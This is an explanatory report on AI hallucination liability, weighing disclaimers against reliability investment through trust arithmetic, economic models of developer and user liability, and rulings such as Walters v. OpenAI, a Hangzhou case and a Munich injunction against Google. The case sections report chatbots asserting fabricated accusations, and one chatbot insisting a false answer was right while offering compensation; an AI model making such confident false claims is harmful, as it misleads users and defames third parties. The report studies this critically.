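# Do AI Firms Gain More by Lowering User Trust than by Improving Reliability?

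## Raising reliability or lowering trust: the basic ideas

AI systems such as ChatGPT answer questions, summarize documents and give advice in fluent prose, but some of what they write is false. Researchers call a plausible but false statement from a model a hallucination. People who believe one may repeat a libel, take the wrong medicine or cite a court case that does not exist. The company that built the system, its developer, can respond by raising the system's reliability, which is how often its answers are correct in actual use. Or it can lower users' trust, which is their belief about how reliable the system is, usually with a notice that AI can make mistakes. The notice is usually much cheaper, and under some laws, rulings and contracts it can determine whether the developer owes anything for the harm.

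If a system is right 85% of the time but its users trust it as if it were right 95% of the time, they expect 5 errors in every hundred answers and get 15. The gap closes if the developer raises reliability to 95% or if trust falls to 85%. Either change makes users' expectations accurate, but only the first reduces the number of errors, from 15 in a hundred to 5.

Gaps of roughly this size exist. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time, so a user who accepted the stated confidence would trust them nine points too much. In experiments for *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), people's confidence in a model's answers matched the answers' accuracy much less closely than the model's own confidence did. Much of the error came from participants giving high confidence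 ratings on questions the models often got wrong.

The harm from the 15 errors depends on whether users check the answers. Suppose that acting on a wrong answer costs a user $100, and that a check takes $10 worth of effort and always finds the right answer. A user who puts the risk of error at 5% expects to lose $5 by not checking, and so accepts the answer. At a 15% risk the expected loss is $15, so checking is worthwhile. In general, with trust *t*, loss *L* and checking cost *c*, checking is worthwhile when *c* is less than (1 − *t*) × *L*. Cutting trust from 95% to 85% therefore changes behavior only where a check costs between 5% and 15% of the loss. If a check costs $20, a user who knows the true risk is 15% still accepts every answer, and all 15 errors cause harm.

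Lower trust also makes the product less useful. A user who checks every answer spends $10 on each check. If each answer saves only $8 of work, the informed user will rightly give up on the system, because checking costs more than the answer saves and accepting answers unchecked loses an average of $7 each. If the system really were 95% reliable, the same user would gain an average of $3 per unchecked answer. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) gives its simulated users the same options (solve the task alone, accept the AI's answer, or verify it at a cost), and they learn the truth about the AI only when they verify. Users who rarely check the AI because they trust it too much are therefore unlikely to find out that they do.

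A general disclaimer that any output may be wrong gives users as much reason to doubt the 85 good answers as the 15 bad ones. A targeted warning marks a particular answer or kind of question as likely to be wrong. Suppose the developer flags 20 of the 100 answers, and those 20 include 12 of the 15 bad ones. If users check the flagged answers and accept the rest, they act on 3 wrong answers.

| | Wrong answers per 100 | Cost to users if a check costs $10 | Cost to users if a check costs $20 |
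|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 15 | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Reliability rises to 95% | 5 | $500 | $500 |
| Trust falls to 85% | 15 | $1,000 | $1,500 |
| Targeted warning on 20 answers | 15 | $500 | $700 |

With these numbers, when answers are easy to check, accurately flagging the doubtful ones helps users as much as raising reliability by ten points. To do this, a developer must know which answers are doubtful. That depends on the model's calibration, which is how closely its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right.

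### Trust and reliance

People often don't act on what they believe, though the arithmetic assumes they do. Trust is an attitude, while reliance is the behavior of acting on a system's output, whatever one thinks of it. Overreliance means acting on output that is wrong. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that the relationship between overreliance and trust is not linear. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) describes a 1994 study by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system helped users judge its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

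In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) showed 500 American adults the same five chatbot conversations about health. One group saw only the usual line, "AI can make mistakes." The others first read cards describing specific risks, with examples. The card readers reported less trust (2.73 against 3.13 on a five-point scale), but they were no more confident in deciding when to use such a system (3.85 against 3.97, a difference that could easily be chance). The study relied on self-reports and did not test whether participants caught wrong answers.

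Users need to catch wrong answers, and an average acceptance rate can hide their failure to do so. Suppose users can't tell which of the 85% system's answers are wrong. They accept 95 of every hundred, then only 85 after reading a disclaimer. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) describes a common measure by which reliance is excessive when the acceptance rate exceeds the system's accuracy. By that measure, these users no longer rely on the system too much. Yet on average they still act on 12.75 wrong answers per hundred, down from 14.25, and they now reject 12.75 right ones, up from 4.25. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which is about AI tools for lawyers, proposes instead measuring how often users accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. A general disclaimer can easily lower the first rate without raising the second much.

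A warning that people see constantly may not lower their trust. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) raises the possibility that they stop noticing it, or read it as a sign of candor and trust the system more.

### Four legal terms

Whether a developer gains by posting a notice depends on the law of liability, and a few American concepts recur throughout the debate.

Under fault-based liability, or negligence, a firm must pay for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) quotes a California jury instruction under which jurors decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. A developer can release a system it knows is imperfect and owe nothing if it took reasonable steps to limit the errors.

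Under strict liability, the injured person does not have to prove carelessness. The law firm Epstein Becker Green explains in *Built to Blame* that the central question is whether the product was defective. This standard does not create liability for every mistake, and it applies only to products. Ramakrishnan notes that no American state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service.

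A design defect is a flaw in how the maker conceived the product. CALI's *Design Defects (Socratic Script)*, a chapter for law students, describes two tests that courts use to identify one. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger and omitting that design made the product not reasonably safe. A disclaimer that lowers expectations to 85% helps a developer under the first test, but it is a weak defense under the second if the developer could reasonably have built the 95% version.

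Failure to warn covers foreseeable risks that reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced. Brookings' *Products liability law as a way to address AI harms* gives the example of a system that reads MRI scans well at high resolution and badly at low resolution, sold to doctors without any mention of resolution. The doctors needed a specific warning about low-resolution scans, because a general warning that AI makes mistakes would not have helped them identify which scans to distrust.

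### How lowered expectations can discharge responsibility

Lower user trust can help a developer defend against defamation claims. A false statement is defamatory only if its audience takes it as fact, so the developer can argue that no reasonable person who had seen the warnings would take a chatbot's output as fact. A Georgia court accepted this argument in *Walters v. OpenAI* (Covington, *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI*, 2025). Tedone's *AI one year on what Walters v OpenAI tells us* (2026) stresses how much weight the court gave to the reader's familiarity with ChatGPT's faults.

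A weakness in this argument is that disclaimers may rarely work as a defense. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) predicted this because a disclaimer helps only if it leads the user to understand the output as untrue. Calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches actual reliability, does not meet this condition, since a user who rates the system at exactly 85% still thinks any given answer is probably right. The paper also predicted that mistakes would become more surprising as systems improve while the old warnings stay up. If courts follow that logic, the liability rule would have the odd effect of making this defense harder to use with each gain in reliability.

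A warning can also count as part of the reasonable care that negligence law requires. According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), the Hangzhou Internet Court cleared a Chinese provider partly because it had reminded users that answers might be inaccurate and partly because it had applied the accuracy measures common in the industry. Where common practice sets the standard, a developer whose rivals' systems are all 85% accurate has little legal reason to reach 95%.

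Finally, a developer can use a contract to place the risk on the user. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, examined the policies of 30 developers. These policies bind users because developers write them into terms of service or licenses. A model card, which describes a model's intended uses and limits, does not bind users in this way. Eight of the 30 policies explicitly prohibited medical advice. A developer with such a clause can tell an injured user that they broke the agreement, even if they never read it.

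Contracts bind only the people who agree to them, so they cannot limit a developer's liability to a stranger whom its chatbot defames. They may not limit its liability to users either. The law professor Mark Geistfeld argues in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* (2026) that American strict liability rests on a warranty in tort that disclaimers do not limit. But Geistfeld would judge a defect by what consumers expect. An adequate warning of inherent dangers lowers that expectation, so under this theory a developer could still reduce its liability by giving one.

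### Honest warning or shifted blame

There is a good case for lowering trust. Some errors are ones no developer can yet remove, and a developer that knows this and doesn't tell its users leaves them worse off. In the example, when checks cost $10, stating the true figure of 85% instead of a false 95% saves users $500 per hundred answers. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) adds the moral reason that people whose trust is misplaced are deluded, and developers ought not to delude them. The judge in *Walters*, whom Goldman quotes in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, made the related practical point that a developer could not run a system like ChatGPT at all if it had to pay for any mistaken output no matter how careful it had been.

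Berengueres and Sandell (2023), in *Applying Standards to Advance Upstream & Downstream Ethics in Large Language Models*, criticize blanket notices as blame shifting, because users end up responsible for misinformation that the company's product generated. They cite a user who compared the notices to the *New York Times* announcing on its front page that its content may be wrong and that the paper isn't responsible. They also note that curating the training data addresses the problem at its source but is expensive, whereas cheap output filtering hides it.

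The newspaper comparison is a little unfair, since editors can read every article before publication and nobody can do that for a chatbot's replies. But newspapers do pay for fact-checkers, and the complaint is strong wherever a developer could make a comparable fix and has chosen the notice instead. It is also strong where users are told to be careful but have no means of checking. Zhou and colleagues point out that people with health questions often lack the medical knowledge to verify an answer.

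Developers still have a reason to want users' trust, because they sell products and people don't pay for answers they won't use. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, a guide for lawyers, imagines a company whose staff argue over how heavily to hedge. Direct answers improve adoption and aggressive disclaimers reduce utility, so the company picks clarity. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one anonymous respondent wrote that the firms deploying AI have "reasons and incentives" not to use the available methods for reducing overreliance. Misplaced trust can also hurt these firms. Microsoft's documentation for Copilot, quoted in *Unmitigated?* (2026), lists "loss of trust" and "product abandonment" among the possible results of overreliance. That risk should give firms a reason to improve reliability, but a weaker one if customers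 often can't verify the quality of what they are using, as *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) argues.

A faint notice under the chat box suits a developer that wants both to attract customers and to protect itself from lawsuits. If courts credit the notice whether or not it lowers users' trust, the developer can keep the 95% trust that brings in customers and still cite the warning when one of them sues.

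## Economic models of who pays for AI errors

When a court gives a developer legal credit for a warning that users ignore, the developer saves money and someone else bears the loss. Economists study how the prospect of this shift affects how much the developer spends on reliability and how carefully users check the AI's output. Their models are small sets of equations describing what each party wants, knows and can do. If its assumptions hold, a model can show the direction of an incentive's effect but not its size in practice, because modelers usually choose numerical values for convenience or leave them unspecified.

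### Care by one party or by both

Much of this work builds on the legal economist Steven Shavell. His 1987 analysis of accident law, as summarized in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), holds that liability should fall on whoever can reduce expected harm at the lowest cost. When several parties could reduce the harm, any party exempt from liability will tend to invest too little in doing so.

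In the theory, the effect of a liability rule depends on whether the victim could also have prevented the accident. If only the developer can prevent an error, making it pay for all the harm (strict liability) gives it a reason to spend on prevention as long as another dollar avoids more than a dollar of harm. Negligence works about as well if courts set the right standard of care. But if users can also protect themselves, full compensation leaves them no financial reason to check for errors. Under negligence, the developer takes reasonable care to avoid paying, and users have a reason to be careful because they bear any remaining losses. Strict liability can have the same effect if courts reduce or deny compensation to careless users.

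Users can catch many hallucinations. *Restraining ChatGPT* (Sarel, 2023) gives the example of ChatGPT citing academic sources that did not exist. An experienced researcher could probably discover this by looking them up, though it takes effort and perhaps some expertise. The economic case for letting disclaimers shift some of the loss to users is that, if users can catch errors with little effort, making them bear part of the loss may prevent more harm than insuring them completely.

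Producers have less reason to improve reliability when users underestimate the risk of failure, a problem the economist Michael Spence took up in *Consumer Misperceptions, Product Failure and Producer Liability* (1977). A buyer who thinks a product never fails won't pay extra for one that fails less often, so the producer earns nothing by making it. Liability can restore the incentive, since the producer then pays for failures whether or not buyers expected them.

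Hay and Spier (2005) studied the harm that users of a product cause to other people. Their main result, as *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) describes it, is that making users solely liable gives the best outcome if users can afford to pay and can see how much the manufacturer has invested in safety. Users who expect to pay for accidents will then pay more for a safer product. If users can't cover the whole loss, making the manufacturer liable for the shortfall may help.

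### A doctor, a developer and a hidden investment

AI users generally can't see how much a developer has spent on reliability. De Chiara and colleagues build their model around this fact. In the model, a professional consults an AI system before making a decision that could hurt someone else.

Suppose a doctor must choose between an established drug and surgery. The drug is safe and gives the doctor a payoff of 0. Surgery gives a payoff of *V*, but with probability *q* the patient is in a "bad state" in which surgery causes the patient harm *H* and the doctor a loss *d*, which represents a damaged reputation and concern about the patient. The paper's plots use *V* = 4, *H* = 20, *d* = 4 and *q* = 30%. With no further information, surgery is a poor choice because it gains 4 but has an expected loss of 7.2 for the patient and doctor combined.

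The AI system gives a "good" or "bad" signal about the patient. With probability ρ, it works from sound information and the signal is correct. Otherwise it hallucinates and gives a random signal, which is correct half the time. The signal is therefore correct with probability ρ + (1 − ρ)/2, or (1 + ρ)/2, which is the system's reliability in the ordinary sense. At ρ = 0.6, the system is right 80% of the time.

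Of 100 patients, 70 are in the good state and 30 in the bad one. The system gives a "good" signal for 56 of the 70 and, wrongly, for 6 of the 30. So 56 of the 62 "good" signals are right, and a doctor who sees one should raise their belief in the good state from 70% to about 90%. In symbols, the new belief is

(1 + ρ)(1 − *q*) / [(1 + ρ)(1 − *q*) + (1 − ρ)*q*].

After a "bad" signal the belief falls to about 37%, and the doctor prescribes the drug.

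Before acting on a "good" signal, the doctor can check it at a cost *k*, here 0.2. If the signal is a hallucination, the check detects it with probability *m*, here 80%. The check never raises a false alarm. A doctor who finds a hallucination has learned nothing about the patient from the signal and returns to the original estimate of 70%.

Whether a doctor gains from checking the AI's signal depends on who pays for the harm. If the doctor pays, operating on a "good" signal without checking it is worth 1.68 to them on average, and checking first raises that to 2.30. If the developer pays, the doctor risks only their reputation, and operating without checking is worth 3.61. The doctor would then operate even after finding a hallucination, so they don't check.

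The developer starts from a publicly known level of ρ and can spend money to raise it, but nobody outside the company can see the spending. The price the doctor pays depends on the reliability they expect, so the developer can't charge more by secretly spending more and doesn't lose sales by secretly spending less. If the doctor bears the liability, the developer therefore spends nothing on improvement, and the doctor, who correctly expects this, pays only for the starting level.

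In principle a high price could signal high quality, but it cannot in this model because a more accurate system costs no more to run per use. This assumption may be too strict, since AI systems that reason for longer before answering do cost more per answer.

A developer that must pay damages has a reason to invest. A small increase in ρ lowers its expected damages at a rate of *qH*/2, because a hallucination misleads the doctor about half of the patients in the bad state. That rate is 3 with the paper's numbers, and the developer keeps investing until further improvement costs as much as it saves. With the cost function used for the paper's plot, it raises ρ from 0.6 to 0.72.

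Repeat business might also reward hidden effort. *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (2025) models a user who leaves for good after suffering a hallucination. The provider works to prevent errors so it can keep collecting the user's payments, and the price must be high enough to make the relationship worth keeping. This gives a provider that owes no damages a reason to be careful, but only if users notice the errors. A patient who gets a plausible but wrong diagnosis, for example, may never trace the harm to the software.

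### When it is better for the user to pay

The table applies De Chiara and colleagues' formulas and plotting values to two starting levels of ρ. Net value is the value of surgery to the doctor minus all harm and the costs of checking and development.

| Starting ρ | Who pays for harm | ρ after investment | Does the doctor check? | Patients harmed per 100 uses | Net value per use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
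| 0.6 | Doctor | 0.60 | Yes | 1.2 | 1.43 |
| 0.6 | Developer | 0.72 | No | 4.2 | 1.38 |
| 0.6 | Nobody | 0.60 | No | 6.0 | 1.04 |
| 0.9 | Doctor | 0.90 | No | 1.5 | 2.36 |
| 0.9 | Developer | 0.98 | No | 0.3 | 2.60 |
| 0.9 | Nobody | 0.90 | No | 1.5 | 2.36 |

At a starting ρ of 0.6, making the developer liable improves the system but leads to more injured patients, because doctors stop checking it. At 0.9, the system is good enough that doctors wouldn't check it even if they were liable. Making doctors liable therefore has no effect, while making the developer liable cuts the harm by more than four-fifths.

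Proposition 2 of the paper states this in general form. Making the user liable can be strictly better only if checking is worth its cost and the starting technology falls in a middle range, where a liable user would check. With the values used for the plots, that range runs from about 0.14 to 0.89. Developer liability becomes the better rule within that range, at about 0.65, when the system is right about 83% of the time. The paper concludes that the best rule may change as AI improves, with users liable for mediocre systems and developers for good ones.

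The crossover point means little, because it depends on a made-up cost function and on checks that are cheap and catch 80% of hallucinations. If checks were worse, developer liability would be better over more of the range. The ranking also assumes that money fully compensates the victims. At 0.6 the two liability rules have almost the same net value, although one leads to more than three times as many patient injuries. The values are close partly because doctors who check also discard hallucinated signals that happened to be right, and so forgo some surgeries that would have gone well. Someone who doubts that damages can make up for a botched operation would favor the rule under which doctors check.

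The results above apply to risky decisions that are worth taking only with good advice. When the risk is low enough that the doctor would choose surgery without any advice (below one in six with these numbers), the doctor responds to a "good" signal in the same way whoever pays for errors. Developer liability is always better in such cases (Proposition 5), because it encourages investment without discouraging any useful checking.

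Making the developer pay for errors doesn't always make users careless, even in high-risk decisions. Proposition 1 covers professionals who care a great deal about their reputation. Once the developer is liable, they may still check a fairly reliable system too little, but they may check a less reliable one more than they should. For example, where a doctor facing the full loss would simply prescribe the drug, one who has shifted the liability may consult the AI, check its answer and go ahead with surgery. If checking is too burdensome to be worth doing for reputation alone, doctors may avoid the system entirely, because they know they won't check its answers and fear the damage to their name. In the same situation, a doctor who bore the full loss would have used the system, checked it and sometimes rightly chosen surgery.

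User liability also looks better in this model than it may be in practice. A liable user in the model checks exactly as much as is socially efficient, but the model has only one user. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), each firm that checks AI output bears the full cost of checking, but also creates precedents, tools and safety knowledge that help other firms. Firms therefore check less than would be best for everyone whenever liability is imperfect.

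### Better checking can mean worse AI

When the developer is liable, users who catch errors also save it money. If users catch a share *m* of hallucinations, the developer's gain from a small increase in ρ falls from *qH*/2 to (1 − *m*)*qH*/2, or from 3 to 0.6 with the values used for plotting.

Suppose the doctor's reputational loss is 20 instead of 4, which is enough to make them check even though the developer pays. If checks catch 80% of hallucinations, the developer raises ρ only from 0.60 to 0.62. If checks caught just 10%, doctors wouldn't check and the developer would raise ρ to 0.72. The reduced investment is harmless in this example because good checking cuts the number of injured patients from 4.2 to 1.1 per hundred uses.

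Proposition 3 shows that the cut in investment can also be too large. The developer can sometimes choose between a system good enough that users will stop checking it and a weaker one that they will check. It considers only its own development costs and damages, not what users spend on checking. As users get better at catching errors, the weaker system becomes cheaper for the developer, who may choose it even when the better one would produce more value overall. By this logic, a warning that gets users to check could reduce spending on reliability even if it had no legal effect.

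Two other improvements can have harmful effects in the model. If professionals care more about their reputations, they may refuse to act on the AI's advice until it reaches a standard that the developer has no incentive to meet, and the developer may stop investing. A better starting technology can also lower combined profits by leading users to drop checks that were still worthwhile.

### Paying only when the user has checked

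The law could instead make the developer pay only if the user checked the answer first. Users would then have a reason to check, and as long as they did, the developer would have a reason to invest in reliability. De Chiara and colleagues find that this conditional rule leads to more checking than is efficient, but that it does better than user liability in many of the cases where user liability had looked best.

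According to Proposition 4, if a court can tell whether the user checked, user liability can be strictly better only under four conditions. Checking must be worthwhile, the starting technology must be in the middle range, the user must have little reputation at stake, and the court must be unable to learn what the check found. When the last two conditions hold, a user can check, find a hallucination, go ahead anyway and leave the developer liable.

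These conditions may not be rare. The paper concedes that users would have to prove that they checked, and often what they found, and that litigating this could be very expensive. A lawyer could perhaps produce a record of searches for each case an AI tool cited, but someone who asked a chatbot about a rash would have little evidence of checking.

AI products commonly tell users to verify what the AI says. Under the conditional rule, users who did so and were still misled would recover their losses from the developer. If the notice works as a complete disclaimer, they recover no more than users who didn't check.

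### What a disclaimer does in the model

De Chiara and colleagues mention disclaimers only at the end. They note that some developers acknowledge their models' imperfections and urge users to verify the output, which may waive some of the developers' legal responsibility. In the paper's model, a fully effective disclaimer moves liability from the developer to the user. If the user is the victim, they bear the whole loss and have every reason to check the output, but the developer has no reason to improve the AI. If the victim is someone else and the user isn't liable either, neither the developer nor the user has a legal reason to take care. De Chiara and colleagues describe this case as combining the worst outcomes of the two liability rules, and it corresponds to the "nobody" rows in the table.

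Disclaimers would do much less harm if buyers could observe reliability (ρ). Making users liable would then give the best result for both checking and investment, as in Hay and Spier. Users would check when they should, and they would pay more for a system that would cost them less in damages, so the developer would invest efficiently. The paper treats hidden investment as the realistic assumption because companies keep the details of their training data and system design private. A developer that wanted buyers' confidence could also volunteer to pay damages, as Microsoft did when it offered to protect customers against copyright claims.

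Courts and lawmakers can also split the loss between developers and users. One paper finds that a larger share for users improves checking and a larger share for developers improves investment, so the best division depends on which matters more. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) considers users who are physicians on fixed pay. They can quickly confirm the AI's advice or make their own diagnosis, which is more accurate but takes more effort. A physician who bears a small part of the loss has little reason to make that effort, so a modest share of liability may not lead to any independent checking.

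### Users who misjudge reliability

The doctor in De Chiara and colleagues' model forms correct expectations about the system, so a disclaimer gives the doctor no new information and can only shift liability. The model therefore leaves out the main argument for warnings, which is that users trust AI too much.

According to De Chiara and colleagues, Llanes and Madio's *Business Strategy and Regulation of Generative AI Firms* (2024) instead assumes that users may misperceive the risks of AI systems. They say it examines how firms behave and how transparency mandates and risk-management requirements can help. Transparency matters more when users misperceive risks, because information can change what they do.

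De Chiara and colleagues' formulas can illustrate the difference, though they did not make this calculation. Suppose the doctor is liable and believes that ρ is 0.9, meaning the AI is right 95% of the time, when it is really 0.6, meaning the AI is right 80% of the time. The doctor doesn't check, and 6 patients in 100 suffer harm. A warning that lowered the doctor's trust to the true figure would lead them to check and reduce the harm to 1.2 patients in 100, a four-fifths reduction without any change in the AI.

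The overconfident doctor would pay up to 2.36 per use, and the well-informed one only 1.43. A developer that doesn't pay for harm would therefore have to cut its price by about two-fifths if the same warning convinced the doctor.

A convincing warning also doesn't solve the problem of hidden investment, because users can learn from it how reliable the system is today but still can't see whether the developer is spending anything to improve it. Misperception and hidden investment need different remedies, and a rule that treats a warning as a complete defense addresses misperception but makes the hidden investment problem worse.

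### How much checking would justify a disclaimer

A simpler example, with numbers invented for this report, shows how much users would have to check before a disclaimer reduced the total cost of errors.

In a simple model, an AI system gives a wrong answer 20% of the time, and each uncaught error causes a loss of 10. The developer can cut the error rate by Δ at a cost of 50Δ² per use, so each further reduction costs more than the last. A fully liable developer minimizes 10(0.2 − Δ) + 50Δ² by choosing Δ = 0.1, which leaves an error rate of 10%. The total cost per use is 1.5, with 1.0 from harm and 0.5 from development.

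If a disclaimer removes 80% of the developer's liability, each error costs the developer only 2. It therefore stops improving reliability at Δ = 0.02, and the error rate stays at 18%. The total cost is 1.82 per use, minus whatever users save by checking, while the developer's share falls from 1.5 to 0.38.

Suppose that catching a share *v* of the errors costs users 0.6*v* per use and avoids harm of 1.8*v*, for a net saving of 1.2*v*. The total under the disclaimer is then 1.82 − 1.2*v*, which is below 1.5 only if *v* is more than about 27%. The table gives the break-even value of *v* for other disclaimers.

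| Liability the disclaimer removes | Error rate | Developer's cost | Cost to others, without checking | Total, without checking | Share of errors users must catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1.50 | 0 | 1.50 | – |
| 50% | 15% | 0.88 | 0.75 | 1.63 | 14% |
| 80% | 18% | 0.38 | 1.44 | 1.82 | 27% |
| 100% | 20% | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 36% |

The comparison favors the disclaimer by assuming that users of the fully liable developer never check. Some would check anyway, out of professional pride or because suing to recover a loss is slow. If they caught the same share of errors under both rules, and the liable developer still kept its error rate at 10%, the 80% disclaimer would come out ahead only above 40%.

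The 27% figure also excludes the effect in Proposition 3. A developer that expects users to catch errors will owe less and spend less, which raises the break-even point to about 29%. The cost of checking matters more. If users had to spend more than about 1.48 per use to catch every error, the 80% disclaimer would raise total costs no matter how careful they were.

Experiments are needed to find out whether real users catch a quarter of the errors, and the share surely differs between a programmer who can run the code and a patient who can't examine their own scan. The developer gains from the disclaimer either way. At the 27% break-even point, where the disclaimer leaves the total cost unchanged, the developer pays about 0.28 per use instead of 1.50. Users and the people they harm pay the other 1.22, unless competition forces the developer to pass its savings on through lower prices.

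## Court rulings on whether disclaimers excuse false AI answers

The examples above assume the share of liability that a disclaimer removes. In practice, judges decide that share, and they have had few chances to do so. Six rulings from the United States, Canada, Germany and China show how they reason. The rulings are a poor guide to how often firms escape liability, because most people who get a false answer from an AI system never sue, and in two of the six cases the plaintiff could not show a loss.

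### A reader who didn't believe the answer

*Walters v. OpenAI* began when the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT produced a summary that falsely said the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzling from the foundation. According to Goldman, Riehl suspected the claim was wrong and knew within 90 minutes that it was false. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia. In May 2025 the court granted OpenAI summary judgment, ruling without a trial because the evidence left nothing for a jury to decide.

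The court concluded that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the summary's accusation as fact without trying to verify it. Riehl had seen ChatGPT invent things before, was using a version whose data ended before the lawsuit began, and had received repeated warnings about mistakes. Because the court weighed the warnings together with Riehl's other knowledge, the ruling gives little guidance about someone who has seen the same warnings but lacks that knowledge.

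Walters would have lost even without the warnings. To prove negligence, he needed evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done to prevent errors, and he offered none. As a public figure, he also had to prove "actual malice," meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. OpenAI's expert called the company's efforts to avoid such errors industry-leading, and Walters didn't rebut this. The court counted the warnings again as part of those efforts. Walters also conceded that he had suffered no actual damages, and he couldn't get punitive damages because he hadn't requested a retraction, as required.

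Goldman observes that if disclaimers alone can defeat a defamation claim, lawsuits of this kind have no future. But he also considers the case so weak that it offers limited lessons. The negligence ruling makes him uneasy too, because a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard. OpenAI will therefore probably always meet that standard, while a smaller developer may not.

The decision comes from a trial court and doesn't bind other courts. Tedone's review of the case a year later mentions no appeal. She leaves open whether courts will still give warnings as much weight when AI is more accurate and more trusted, since users who trust a system are more likely to take its answers as fact despite any disclaimer.

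### A campus that didn't exist

The Hangzhou Internet Court's case also involved a user who caught the error. Zhejiang Fazhi Bao (2026), a Chinese legal newspaper, reports that in June 2025 a man asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to a university and received false information about one of its campuses. When he objected, the chatbot insisted that the campus existed and offered him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong. After he gave it the admissions information from the university's website, the chatbot conceded the error and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

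The developer replied that the chatbot's offer didn't bind the company, that the company had taken reasonable care and that the user had lost nothing. The court agreed that the offer wasn't binding. Under Chinese law an AI system is not a legal person, so it can't make a promise, either on its own behalf or as the company's agent.

The court treated AI-generated content as a service, so strict liability for defective products did not apply. A user must therefore prove that the developer was at fault and that the error caused actual harm, according to Sixth Tone, an English-language Chinese news site. The court found no fault because of the reminders and industry-standard accuracy measures, and the user hadn't shown any harm. The lawyer Ivy Liang cites retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents before it answers, as an example of the technical safeguards that have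 helped Chinese providers defend against such claims.

A general notice reminded the user that any answer might be wrong, but the chatbot assured him that this one was right and offered to compensate him if it wasn't. The court gave legal weight only to the notice. This did no harm here because the user had already found the correct information. A more trusting applicant might have paid more attention to the assurance, which was specific and came mid-conversation.

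The court almost certainly ruled in December 2025, as CTILS says, although Liang says January 2026. The Chinese business site Huxiu republished a law firm's analysis of the ruling on January 12, and Sixth Tone reported later that month that the court had dismissed the suit "last month." Neither side appealed, and the judgment is final.

### Google's AI Overviews

The Munich Regional Court I (2026) took a very different view of what readers know. Two related publishing companies had sued Google over its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear with search results. When someone typed the name of the publisher's online shop, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam." The overview for that search began with "Yes" and described the business as known for dubious practices. It also listed the features of the supposed scam and advised readers what to do about it.

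The overview had mixed up the publishers with unrelated companies. Its first source was a law firm's article that, as the marketing news site PPC Land notes, didn't mention the publishers. The publishers complained on February 2, 2026, but a search eight days later still produced similar text. On May 28 the court issued a preliminary injunction forbidding Google to repeat most of the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

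At the hearing, Google argued that users know they can't blindly trust AI-generated information and can check it by following the links. The court accepted that this might be true but held that it made no difference, because a speaker generally remains liable for a false statement even if the audience could have disproved it with further research. German press law already applies this principle to people who read only the front page, so a newspaper can't excuse a false headline by pointing to an accurate article inside if the headline makes sense on its own.

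The court added that the overview was complete in itself and gave no hint of being unreliable, so users normally had no reason to check it. It also noted that Google's argument worked against the product, because the overviews would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for them if everyone treated them as unreliable and checked every link.

The overview carried no warning, though a three-dot symbol on the page opened a box of information about the source. A visible notice might have weakened the court's point that users had no reason to check, but it wouldn't have affected the court's other reasons. The court held that the overview was Google's own statement because the AI had composed it in its own words and structure, and above all because it contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. If Google weren't responsible for those claims, the publishers would have had nobody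 to sue, since the linked websites hadn't made them. The injunction also didn't depend on fault, so Google couldn't have avoided it by citing a notice as proof that it had been careful.

A general notice that "AI can make mistakes" would probably not have changed the result. German courts read a statement in the context its audience sees, so a notice could have affected how the court interpreted the overview, but this one would have left the accusation of fraud intact. A specific warning that no source connected the publishers to the suspect companies might have changed the result, but a system that could produce that warning could have left out the accusation instead.

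Google also argued that there was no danger of repetition because its machine learning had since revised the text. The court was unconvinced because nobody could reliably rule out the algorithm producing the claims again.

Google said in June that it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). No decision on the appeal appears to have been reported. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability highly unusual.

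Other German courts may not adopt the theory. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) compares the Munich judgment with a Berlin ruling issued four days later. The Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair competition claims over AI search summaries, reasoning that users understand the summaries as compilations of what other websites say and that the search company only provides the technical framework. That reasoning fits a faithful summary better than it fits the Munich overview, whose worst claims did not come from any website. Grünecker still considers the Berlin approach more realistic and warns that treating every output as the company's own statement would encourage overly restrictive moderation.

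### A disclaimer the court couldn't examine

Google also relied on disclaimers and on *Walters* in the Delaware Superior Court's *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). Robert Starbuck, a filmmaker and activist, sued over 22 statements that he says Google's AI tools made about him between August and October 2025. They included fabricated sexual assault accusations and criminal convictions. Google doesn't contend that any of the statements were true.

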